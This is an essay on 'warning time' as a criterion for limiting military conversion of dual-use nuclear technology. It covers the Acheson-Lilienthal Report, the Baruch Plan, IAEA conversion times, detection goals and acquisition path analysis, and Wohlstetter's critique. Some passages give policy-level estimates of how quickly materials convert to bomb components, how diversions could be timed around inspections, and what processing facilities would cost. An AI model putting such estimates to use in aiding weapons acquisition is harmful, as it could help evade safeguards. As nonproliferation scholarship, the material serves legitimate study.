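# Warning time as a design criterion for limiting the military conversion of dual-use technology

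## What the warning-time criterion is and where it began

Warning time is the time other countries have left to act once they notice that a country has begun turning a peaceful technology into a weapon. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, and the standard case is a uranium enrichment plant. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that fuels most reactors and can also be used to make a bomb. An enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb designers want about 90. The same machines can do both jobs, so an operator with a stock of reactor fuel can make bomb material by feeding the fuel back in and enriching it further.

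A plant that can serve both peaceful purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones is a dual-use technology. Nobody can tell from the building what its owner intends, and those intentions may change ten years later. Governments that don't want to ban the plant can instead ask how long the owner would take to turn it to weapons production, and whether anyone would find out in time to respond.

A few terms make the question exact. Conversion is the turning of a peaceful material, facility or system to weapons use, and the conversion time runs from the first step to a usable weapon or weapon component. Other states rarely see the first step as it happens; the gap between that step and the moment they notice is the detection delay. Subtract the delay from the conversion time and what remains is the warning time. Response time is how long other states need to confirm the violation, decide what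 to do, and act with effect. Under the warning-time criterion, a technology is acceptable in national hands only if

**conversion time − detection delay ≥ response time.**

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country would need ten months to get from its fuel plant to a bomb. Inspectors visit every two months, so a diversion that starts the day after a visit could go undetected for two months, leaving eight months of warning. Other governments would need nine months to respond: one to confirm the finding, three to agree on sanctions, and five for the sanctions to hurt enough to change the country's policy. The plant fails the criterion because the response would take longer than the warning allows. It would pass if cameras cut the detection delay to two weeks. It would also pass if the owner shipped its reactor fuel abroad as soon as it was made, so that a bomb effort had to start from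 raw uranium and took twelve months, or if the other governments agreed on sanctions in advance, removing the three months of negotiation.

Better detection can lengthen the warning only up to the full conversion time, because the detection delay can't fall below zero. A technology whose conversion time is shorter than the response time therefore fails the criterion however good the inspectors are. If a plant is three weeks from a bomb, even perfect cameras give only three weeks' notice. If detection takes longer than conversion, the first thing anyone notices is the finished weapon. That is the fear about the covert route, in which conversion happens at hidden sites.

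The warning time also depends on the chosen endpoint. "A usable weapon" might mean one crude bomb or enough bombs to fight a war, and the time needed for each can differ greatly. For example, the one-year figure that negotiators adopted for Iran in 2015 covers only the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb.

### The nuclear terms

Fissile material can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb, and obtaining it is usually the slowest and most expensive part of building one. The two main kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the first by separating uranium isotopes according to their tiny difference in weight, because the isotopes are chemically almost identical. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until someone dissolves the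 fuel and extracts it, which is called reprocessing. Ordinary chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding. A country can therefore get material for a bomb through enrichment or through a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and both routes use equipment that also has civilian uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors that equipment. Its safeguards use accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the agency can raise an alarm but can't stop a country from diverting the material.

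### The report of March 1946

The first full statement of the criterion is eleven years older than the IAEA. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada had declared that they would seek international control of atomic energy, and the American Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary, to work out what that might involve. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, was their chairman. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the physicist among them, and the other three came from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They toured Oak Ridge, where the enrichment plants stood, and Los Alamos, and finished in about seven weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International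 Control of Atomic Energy*, set six conditions for any adequate plan. Most people know the document as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. In paraphrase, the conditions are these:

1. The plan must cut the problem of enforcement down to a manageable size.
2. It must provide clear and reliable danger signals when a nation takes steps that do or may mark the start of atomic warfare, early enough for other nations, alone or together, to act.
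3. If the plan fails or international relations collapse, a nation such as the United States must still be relatively secure compared with any other.
4. The plan must not consist only of policing. It must also develop the useful side of atomic energy.
5. It must be flexible enough to cope with new dangers as the field develops.
6. It must involve international action and keep rivalry between nations out of the dangerous work.

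The condition about danger signals is the warning-time criterion. The consultants wrote that the signals "must flash early enough to leave time adequate" for others to respond. They did not express this as an inequality or specify how much time would be adequate, but the condition contains the criterion's parts: a first step, a signal, and an interval after the signal that is long enough for that response.

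Most proposals at the time combined a treaty outlawing the bomb with a corps of inspectors. The consultants began with the same idea and unanimously dropped it. Peaceful and military work share many of the same steps, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant sees lawful activity almost until the moment of misuse. No single checkpoint would be reliable enough, so inspectors would have to cover every stage from mine to weapon, and they would have to know each plant as well as its operators did. They would also struggle to find a plant that worked on a principle they didn't know. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, the type of enrichment plant then running at Oak Ridge, and those inspectors would have to check up on individuals as well as on meters and accounts. Good scientists wouldn't want the job, and the public would resent the inspections, in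 America as much as anywhere. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own. The figure of 300 is out of date because cameras and sensors now do much of the monitoring, but it is still hard to infer intentions from a lawful plant.

Their remedy was to change what counts as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any uranium mine in national hands would then be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to wait for evidence about where the ore was going. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light". In the terms of the inequality, this would shorten the detection delay by moving the alarm to the earliest step that outsiders can see. How early that is depends on how well a country can hide its work,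 and the consultants were less sure about this than they sometimes sounded. In one chapter they conceded that a government might conceal even a vast effort, but in another they thought that, with the Authority in place, a secret programme from mine to bomb would involve so many difficult undertakings that it "should be impossible to hide".

### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants thought an authority that owned everything nuclear would be intolerable to live under, so they looked for work that could stay in national and private hands. They called an activity dangerous if, as built or after subtle alterations, it solved any one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, or using these materials to make weapons. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were therefore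 dangerous. Thorium came under the same rule because a reactor that starts with some uranium can turn thorium into bomb material. The consultants classed as safe radioactive tracers for medicine and science, and small research reactors whose fuel was too impure and too small in quantity for a bomb.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called large power reactors, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, a marginal case. Such a reactor would hold enough fissile material to matter, but the report classed it as safe, under some supervision, if its fuel was "denatured", meaning that the Authority had mixed in something to spoil it as an explosive. The report based this judgment on how long conversion would take. A government that wanted the material would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of its radioactive waste products, separate it from the denaturant (which the report called a fairly major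 technical undertaking), and build plants for making weapons. The report estimated that all this would take some two or three years for a small number of bombs, and that most of the work would be conspicuous.

They also wanted to build the delay into the reactor itself. A licensed power reactor should have no provision for inserting uranium or thorium, from which it could breed new bomb material, and its iron or lead structural parts should be impossible to remove, so that nobody could replace them with uranium. This design rule applies the warning-time criterion, because it makes a reactor acceptable on the grounds that misusing it would take long and visible work.

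The consultants acknowledged two weaknesses. First, safe reactors would run on fuel from dangerous ones, with about one kilowatt generated in a dangerous plant for every kilowatt in a safe one, so roughly half of all atomic power would have to remain an international monopoly. Second, the boundary between safe and dangerous would move as techniques improved. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The consultants thought this would probably always be so, but added that "it is not a law of nature". Their caution was justified, since the gas centrifuges that later replaced diffusion plants take up far less room and use far less power.

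### Strategic balance

Even an internationally owned plant has to stand on some country's soil, and the consultants didn't expect the Authority to hold its plants against the host nation's army. A United Nations guard would be a token. Instead, the Authority would spread its reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles to keep what the consultants called a strategic balance among nations. If a government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep stocks small, and denatured or dilute wherever practicable, so that nobody could seize material that was nearly ready to use in a bomb.

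Seizure would also be detected almost immediately, so nearly all of the conversion time would be warning time. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes seizure as an instant and dramatic danger signal, after which "a year or more" would pass before the seizing country could have enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

The other countries would use their year in part to arm themselves. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected the plan to give the United States time to take over the facilities at hand and prepare for atomic warfare. This is an odd version of the criterion. If both sides start with equal plants, the response takes about as long as the conversion did and starts a little later, so strictly the inequality fails by a small margin. The balance between the plants makes that failure bearable, because the aggressor's lead is no longer than the time its rivals took to notice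 the conversion and decide to respond. Countries with no plant on their soil would have to hope that another country responded for them.

### Denaturing and the statement of 9 April

The estimate of two or three years for a power reactor depended on denaturing, an idea the public made more of than the consultants had intended. Denaturing a bomb material means adding another isotope of the same element that makes it useless as an explosive but leaves it usable as fuel. Chemical processing can't separate the isotopes, so recovering the explosive requires an isotope-separation plant of the same general kind as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The isotope added to uranium-235 is ordinary uranium-238, so the low-enriched fuel in most of today's power reactors is in effect denatured bomb material.

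General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, convened leading scientists from the project to correct the misunderstanding, and the State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. The twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both sat on Lilienthal's board. They judged that building plants to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If such plants already existed, significant bomb production would be only "some months" away. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would therefore be unwise to count on denaturing for even a year's delay. They added that for some materials the denaturant would make a weapon much less effective but not impossible.

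A hidden plant can shorten the warning time without shortening the conversion time. Suppose a government spends eighteen months building one in secret and then needs five months to process its reactor fuel into bombs, and the world notices only when the fuel leaves the reactor. The conversion time is still twenty-three months, but the warning time is five. An estimate of how long a given material takes to become a bomb therefore also depends on what other facilities the country has, and it is only as reliable as the assurance that there are no secret plants.

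### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to present an American proposal. Baruch's circle had doubts about the other side of the inequality, the response time. After a conversation with Oppenheimer at Baruch's house on 5 April, Baruch's aide John Hancock noted that before the war everyone had known quite well what Germany and Japan were doing, yet the other countries had not prepared. He doubted that America would have gone to war even on official information, or that it would readily launch an atomic attack because some country had broken the rules. To him, this was "the crux of the issue". If he was right, a response might never come, however long the warning.

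Baruch's speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' scheme, including the Authority and the spreading of plants among nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a history of the talks, his one major change concerned enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately not addressed, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted penalties set in advance, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on this issue. He argued that both were needed because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for extended debate. His estimate was for a single bomb, whereas the consultants had estimated the time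 needed to build an arsenal, and he granted that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. He also thought the public had overestimated denaturing.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, within three months of ratification, and would discuss control afterwards. He rejected any change to the veto. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former adviser to the French delegation, recalled the dispute in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986). The Americans, who were sending their armies home and relying on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe, wanted the Soviet Union opened up before they disarmed. The Soviet government relied on the secrecy of its factory and base locations as protection against atomic attack, and would open nothing until the Americans had disarmed. Quick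 detection requires inspection by outsiders, which Moscow saw as a military risk in itself.

The transition would also have been unequal. Until the Authority built plants elsewhere, all the working ones would be in the United States, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that a breakdown during that period would leave their country in a favourable position. From Moscow's perspective, the country proposing the rules was also the only one that could quickly convert plants to military use.

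At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. The Department of Energy history counts the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949 (Wu, *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for Congress), by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the warning-time criterion was never tried. Better drafting probably would not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined".

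In June 1947 Gromyko made a new proposal, under which nations would keep all their nuclear plants and an international commission would inspect them periodically. The Western majority rejected it, but the world ended up with roughly this arrangement, and Goldschmidt pointed out how closely the proposed commission resembled the later IAEA. Lilienthal's consultants had seen no hope of safety if nations owned the dangerous plants. Once nations did own them, someone had to work out how close each kind of material was to being usable in a bomb, and the IAEA eventually drew up conversion times to measure this.

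## Conversion time: how far a nuclear material is from a bomb

National ownership of the dangerous plants became the rule under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. In 1972 the IAEA issued a model for these agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The stated objective of the checks, called safeguards, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means moving material from peaceful use to weapons or an unknown purpose. The drafters defined neither "timely" nor "significant", so the text did not establish how often inspectors should visit a plant or how much missing material should cause alarm.

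The IAEA passed the problem to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. The American physicist Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the group wanted numbers for four things: how much material counts as significant, how soon the IAEA should detect a loss, how likely it should be to detect one, and how often it could tolerate a false alarm. The group proposed values in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA acknowledged that physics alone could not determine these values because choosing them also involved policy.

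### Significant quantities

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA defines as at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The threshold is higher for natural and low-enriched uranium because they need much more work before use in a bomb. It is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

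Conversion time depends on how much material a bomb is assumed to need, because it runs until a country has enough finished material for one. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued that the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. Cochran, who worked there, noted that reducing them that much could change the conversion times considerably. The IAEA had already acknowledged in its booklet that countries with advanced weapons could manage with less, but it treated them as special cases. Its 2022 glossary gives the same values as the 2001 edition.

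### Days, weeks and months

The IAEA (2022) publishes its current conversion times in the *Safeguards Glossary*, a reference book with no legal force. The table lists them beside the detection goals, the longest delays the IAEA has aimed to allow before noticing that a significant quantity is missing. Uranium-233 is the bomb material that a reactor makes from thorium.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
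|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | Order of days (7–10) | One month |
| Pure compounds of these materials, unused fuel containing plutonium, scrap | Order of weeks (1–3) | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated (used) fuel | Order of months (1–3) | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and uranium-233; thorium | Order of months (3–12) | One year |

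The material in each row needs more work than the material in the row above. Metal needs only shaping, while a compound must first be converted to metal. Used fuel must be reprocessed before that conversion, and low-enriched uranium needs either further enrichment or time in a reactor.

The last row covers both natural uranium, which has not been enriched, and uranium enriched to 19.9 per cent. According to figures in an Australian government paper, *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, uranium at 19.9 per cent has already had about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 93 per cent. Because this range is so wide, analysts calculate a breakout time for a particular country from its actual stocks and centrifuges.

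All the estimates assume that the country already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, for instance by making dummy components from a substitute material, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimates cover the time until the metal components are ready. The IAEA leaves out the time needed to carry the diverted material to the conversion plant, assemble the bomb, and do anything with it afterwards.

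These assumptions explain why the figures are so much shorter than those of 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* allowed two or three years for a government to get a small number of bombs out of a power reactor, including the time to build the necessary plants. The IAEA allows one to three months for used fuel because it assumes the plants already exist. Cochran cites two American studies of how long it would take to get a small, hastily built reprocessing plant ready. An Oak Ridge study estimated four to six months from the start of construction, with the first plutonium about a week later. A Sandia Laboratories study estimated about eight months of preparation. Adding these estimates to the IAEA's figure gives very roughly five to eleven months for a country that starts with used fuel and no plant. The extra months provide warning only if somebody notices the construction.

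The IAEA set its goals for timely detection when it planned inspections on the assumption that any country might be able to process diverted material (IAEA, 2014). This assumption let it use the same figures for every country, without having to decide which governments could hide a processing plant.

### How conversion time sets the inspection schedule

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and states that it should roughly match the conversion time. If inspectors visit a store of used fuel every three months and conversion also takes three months, a government could remove fuel the day after a visit and finish its last component just as the inspectors return.

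This is a weaker rule than the warning-time criterion, because it asks only that the warning time not be negative and leaves nothing for the response. (American law on nuclear exports does ask for time to respond, under the name of "timely warning".)

The goals don't always meet even the weaker rule. A country that needs seven to ten days to turn metal into bomb components could have them ready about three weeks before a monthly inspection revealed the loss. With used fuel, the discovery could come up to two months too late, and with low-enriched uranium, up to nine months. These are worst cases, in which the country works in the shortest time listed in the table and times its diversion perfectly, but a government planning a diversion would presumably try to do both.

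Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA turned the goals into the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the checks for each type of facility and specified how often and how thoroughly inspectors should carry them out. The inspection goal for a plant had two parts. The timeliness part concerned a sudden loss of a significant quantity at any point in the year, and the quantity part concerned the loss of that much over a whole accounting period, usually a year. According to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, the IAEA in practice put more emphasis on the quantity part when it evaluated its results.

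### Cochran's test against 1945

There is hardly any public evidence on how long conversion takes, because the countries that have done it keep the details secret. Cochran found a partial exception in the record of Little Boy, the uranium bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. This case fits the IAEA's assumptions well, because the United States had assembled and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts before all the uranium was available.

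Cochran used production and shipping dates to estimate that Oak Ridge had probably not made enough highly enriched uranium for the bomb before 14 July. The metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos by road and rail, and the last finished components left Albuquerque by air on the morning of 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made the last of them in nine days or less. Cochran concluded that seven to ten days was a reasonable figure for a country today, especially as the IAEA assumes a bomb with fewer components to make.

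This test is a single case, from a laboratory with exceptional staff and a wartime deadline. The nine-day upper limit also depends on Cochran's estimate of when Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium. If the uranium was ready a few days earlier, the limit rises by the same amount. Even so, given this record, it is hard to argue that the IAEA's figure for metal is far too short.

Cochran was more critical of the rest of the table. He thought three weeks was too long for pure compounds and twelve months too long for low-enriched uranium. A country that had a hidden enrichment plant or reconfigured a declared one, he argued, might need only weeks or months to convert low-enriched uranium. He accepted one to three months for used fuel, except where the country already ran a reprocessing plant. He argued that separated plutonium could go missing there within the margin of measurement error, so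 the estimate should start from the row for pure compounds.

He objected mainly to the detection goals. He found it "puzzling" that the goal for metal was a month when the IAEA itself thought conversion took seven to ten days. He added that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals implied. He thought even a goal that matched the conversion time would be inadequate, because ten days would not be enough for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board and the Board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. He concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and should not have enrichment or reprocessing plants. This is close to the list of dangerous activities that Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to take out of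 national hands.

### Why the goals are looser than the conversion times

The IAEA's booklet, written about twenty years earlier, explains most of what puzzled Cochran. The advisory group had recommended a detection time of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time. The IAEA took this to mean within a factor of one to three, so a conversion time of ten days allowed a detection time of up to a month.

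The IAEA allowed this slack because full inventories interrupt production. To be sure that nothing is missing from a plant that handles powders or liquids, the operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and measure everything, which often takes longer than seven to ten days. If the IAEA had demanded a full inventory at that interval, the plant would never have produced anything. The booklet put the practical maximum at four a year and noted that most operators would be reluctant to accept more than one or two. Between full inventories, inspectors had to rely on seals, cameras and partial inventories, and at some larger plants they were present permanently.

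The booklet also played down the danger of a sudden diversion. A government would know that the next inventory would expose it, and it could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice. A slow diversion of small amounts seemed more likely, and a short detection time matters less in that case because the material takes so long to accumulate. North Korea weakened the argument about notice in January 2003, when it announced that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect.

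The IAEA's better argument is about deterrence. A government that expects inspectors to catch it, and fears the consequences, may leave the material alone even if they would catch it two weeks too late to stop the bomb. On this view, the goals are planning guidelines for keeping the risk of exposure high, so they can be longer than the conversion time without contradiction. But meeting them is then no evidence that other countries would have time to act. The practical limits also can't explain the whole gap between the goals and the conversion time, since in the early 1980s the IAEA was aiming for two to three weeks at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and by 2001 the published goal was a month.

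Technology has since made detection less dependent on inspectors' visits. The IAEA reported that by the end of 2013 it had 278 surveillance and radiation systems sending data to headquarters from 123 facilities. It also had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities, which make it harder to time a diversion for the day after a visit. Where a camera monitors a sealed store, the detection delay may be much shorter than the interval between inspections.

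Cameras are less help when the question is whether a measurement is wrong. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisited a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The smallest loss that accounting alone can be expected to reveal is

**E = 3.29 × σ × A,**

where σ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. The factor 3.29 is twice 1.645. The alarm threshold has to sit 1.645 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, and a real loss has to be another 1.645 above the threshold for the inspectors to catch it 95 per cent of the time. For Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, with an error of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, Miller got 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.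 More frequent inventories reduce A, and better instruments reduce σ, but the first of these costs production.

Lyman also described two real discrepancies. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the accounts didn't reveal the loss for some eight months. Thorp was under the safeguards of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, which had the same goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg within a month. The plutonium never left the building, and guards or radiation monitors might have caught a real removal sooner, so the case shows a weakness in the accounting rather than in the whole system. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, inventories had by 1994 fallen short by about 69 kg of plutonium. The likely explanation was dust stuck in the equipment, but the instruments weren't accurate enough to rule out the diversion of enough plutonium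 for a bomb. The operator spent 100 million dollars on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the gap was below 10 kg. Explaining the shortfall took more than two years after it became public. That delay counts towards the response time, because other countries can hardly act on a discrepancy while it may still have an innocent explanation.

### Planning for a whole country

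After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how much nuclear weapons work Iraq had hidden from the IAEA. Checking declared plants more often would not have solved this problem. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a country accepts it and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or hidden nuclear work, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion".

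According to the Australian paper, the detection goal for used fuel in such a country went from three months to one year. If inspectors have good reason to think that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it would have to build one first, which lengthens the conversion time. The scientists' April 1946 statement on denaturing used the same reasoning. Lyman doubted that inspectors could be sure enough about hidden plants, because the IAEA's own head of safeguards had conceded that the new powers could not guarantee finding every hidden site. Lyman also feared that the IAEA would neglect its accounting at declared sites.

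The IAEA now plans its work country by country, using a method called acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a series of steps by which a country could obtain one significant quantity of bomb material in metal form. Analysts list the technically plausible paths, given the country's plants, materials and skills, and estimate how long each would take. They don't consider whether the government wants a bomb, and they leave out the work of building the weapon.

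One path might begin with used reactor fuel, which the country would have to divert and reprocess in secret before turning the plutonium into metal. The IAEA sets an objective for detecting each step and chooses measures to match. Accounting and inspections can reveal missing fuel, and checks on the layout of a declared laboratory can reveal reprocessing there. To detect hidden conversion to metal, analysts study published information and, where the Additional Protocol applies, inspectors can ask to visit other sites. How often and how thoroughly inspectors check for a step depends partly on the country's technical ability, how close the material is to use in a weapon, and how many paths include that step. Detecting an early step is more useful because the time needed for all the remaining steps counts as warning.

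The definition of detection time changed accordingly, from a limit on how late the IAEA could be in 2001 to an estimate, in the 2022 glossary, of the time available to detect a step on a path, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. Inspectors therefore have more time when a country's path is longer, whatever row of the table its material is in. The definition still includes no time for a response. The 2022 edition also dropped the previous edition's entry on the one-month, three-month and one-year goals from the chapter on safeguards concepts. The old schedule has not disappeared, however. In its 2014 report the IAEA said that activities based on the Safeguards Criteria would remain the main basis for inspecting declared plants in countries without the broader conclusion.

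The IAEA had drawn up individual plans for 133 countries with comprehensive agreements by the end of 2022, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, counted 132 such plans, of which 67 were for countries with the broader conclusion.

The new method suits the warning-time criterion better than the table does, because it takes account of plants that a country would still have to build, but it also depends much more on judgement. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods of path analysis alongside historical evidence and found that estimates of how long a path takes can be very uncertain and subject to bias. If the estimate for a country is too long, the IAEA would inspect that country too seldom. The fixed table avoided this error by treating every country as if it had already built the plants it needed.

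The IAEA has tried to make these judgements more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that IAEA analysts use to map the paths a country could take to a bomb, apply standard targets for covering them, and calculate the minimum frequency and thoroughness of each check. Kim and colleagues had called replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious. The tool should at least make two teams with the same information more likely to reach the same schedule, though both schedules will be wrong if the teams underestimate how quickly the country could build a plant.

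## Timely warning: how much time a response needs

The IAEA's timetables end when an inspector discovers that material is missing. The other side of the inequality depends on what other governments do next and how long they take. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, addressed this in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" At the time, arms control experts were arguing mostly about how to catch violations. Iklé objected that "detecting violations is not enough", because only the political and military consequences decide whether the violator gains in the end (passage reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

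The year before, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He distinguished four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and military measures that go further. These take very different amounts of time, so a response time means little unless the response is specified. Newspapers can condemn a violation the next morning, but a country that gave up a weapon under a treaty may need years to rebuild it.

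### Wohlstetter's argument

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device it had made with Canadian and American help accepted for peaceful purposes. Two years later the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter published "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski 2009). India had, at the least, ignored what its suppliers meant by "peaceful", but Wohlstetter worried more about countries that would follow every rule.

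His starting point is that a country without nuclear weapons may lawfully own bomb material. The rules forbade making a bomb but let a government hold separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for research or fuel, as long as inspectors could count it. Meanwhile, the government could also study bomb design and test the non-nuclear parts. Between mid-1968 and spring 1976, the United States itself exported 104 kg of separated plutonium (13 significant quantities) to Japan and 349 kg (more than 40) to West Germany, as well as over three tonnes of highly enriched uranium to the two countries together.

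A country in that position has very little left to do. Wohlstetter thought it could come "within hours of a bomb", and he compared it with the United States in the spring of 1947. The world regarded the United States as the nuclear power then, although its plutonium bombs lay in crates as kits. Their explosive blocks had to dry after gluing, and putting one bomb together would have taken several days even for a skilled team, which the United States did not have.

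How much work remains depends on the form of the plutonium, and Wohlstetter estimated what the facilities for each form would cost. Extracting plutonium from used fuel takes remote handling behind six or seven feet of shielding, in a plant that might cost $75 million to $100 million. Extracting it from fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium and uranium but is not yet highly radioactive, might take a small laboratory costing $235,000. Plutonium already separated as an oxide or nitrate could be turned into metal within a week in a facility costing about $1.4 million. The estimate for mixed-oxide fuel mattered because some proposals would have banned reprocessing in countries without nuclear weapons but still let them import that fuel.

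Many people in the nuclear industry thought that plutonium could be denatured, or made unsuitable for weapons. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for a long time builds up plutonium-240, an isotope whose neutrons can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and reduce its yield. French, German and Swedish experts had said that such plutonium was of little or no military use. Wohlstetter answered by citing a memorandum that Oppenheimer wrote just after the first nuclear test in July 1945. Oppenheimer estimated that the first plutonium bomb used in combat had about a 12 per cent chance of falling short of its best yield, a 6 per cent chance of yielding less than 5,000 tons of TNT equivalent, and a 2 per cent chance of yielding less than 1,000 tons. He expected that even a bad result would not be much below 1,000 tons unless a component failed. More plutonium-240 makes early detonation more likely,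 but the minimum yield stays about the same.

That minimum is still very destructive, because the area that blast destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of the yield. If a bomb yields one kiloton when its builders expected eight, the ratio of the areas is

**(1/8)^(2/3) = 1/4,**

so the bomb destroys a quarter of the expected area, though it has only an eighth of the energy.

The last premise is that even perfect inspectors could give only a few hours' notice, because the warning can't last longer than the conversion. They would also have nothing to report before the conversion began, because holding the material breaks no rule. There might be no plan for them to uncover, since the government could collect plutonium for its power programme in good faith and decide to build a bomb only years later.

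Wohlstetter concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should have no access to separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good the inspections. He wanted the United States to put off separating plutonium at home for at least five or ten years, keep refusing to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sell low-enriched fuel on equal terms to any country that agreed to do without both kinds of plant. The United States would lease the fuel or otherwise arrange to get it back after use.

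The argument holds whether governments need three months or three years to respond, as long as they need more than a week or so. It is much weaker for low-enriched uranium and used fuel, where conversion takes months and the response time starts to matter.

### Energy, reliable supply and allies

Supporters of reprocessing replied that the world would need plutonium as fuel because uranium was scarce. Wohlstetter thought they had relied on inflated forecasts. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission had expected the country to have 300 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1985. By 1976 the official forecast had fallen to 145 or less, and enough low-cost uranium was expected to be available for that. He calculated that even if separating plutonium cost nothing, using it in existing reactors would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 per cent. Breeder reactors, which produce more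 plutonium than they consume, do need separated plutonium, but the American decision on whether to build them commercially was not due until 1986. He has turned out to be right, since uranium has not run out and only a handful of breeders operate today.

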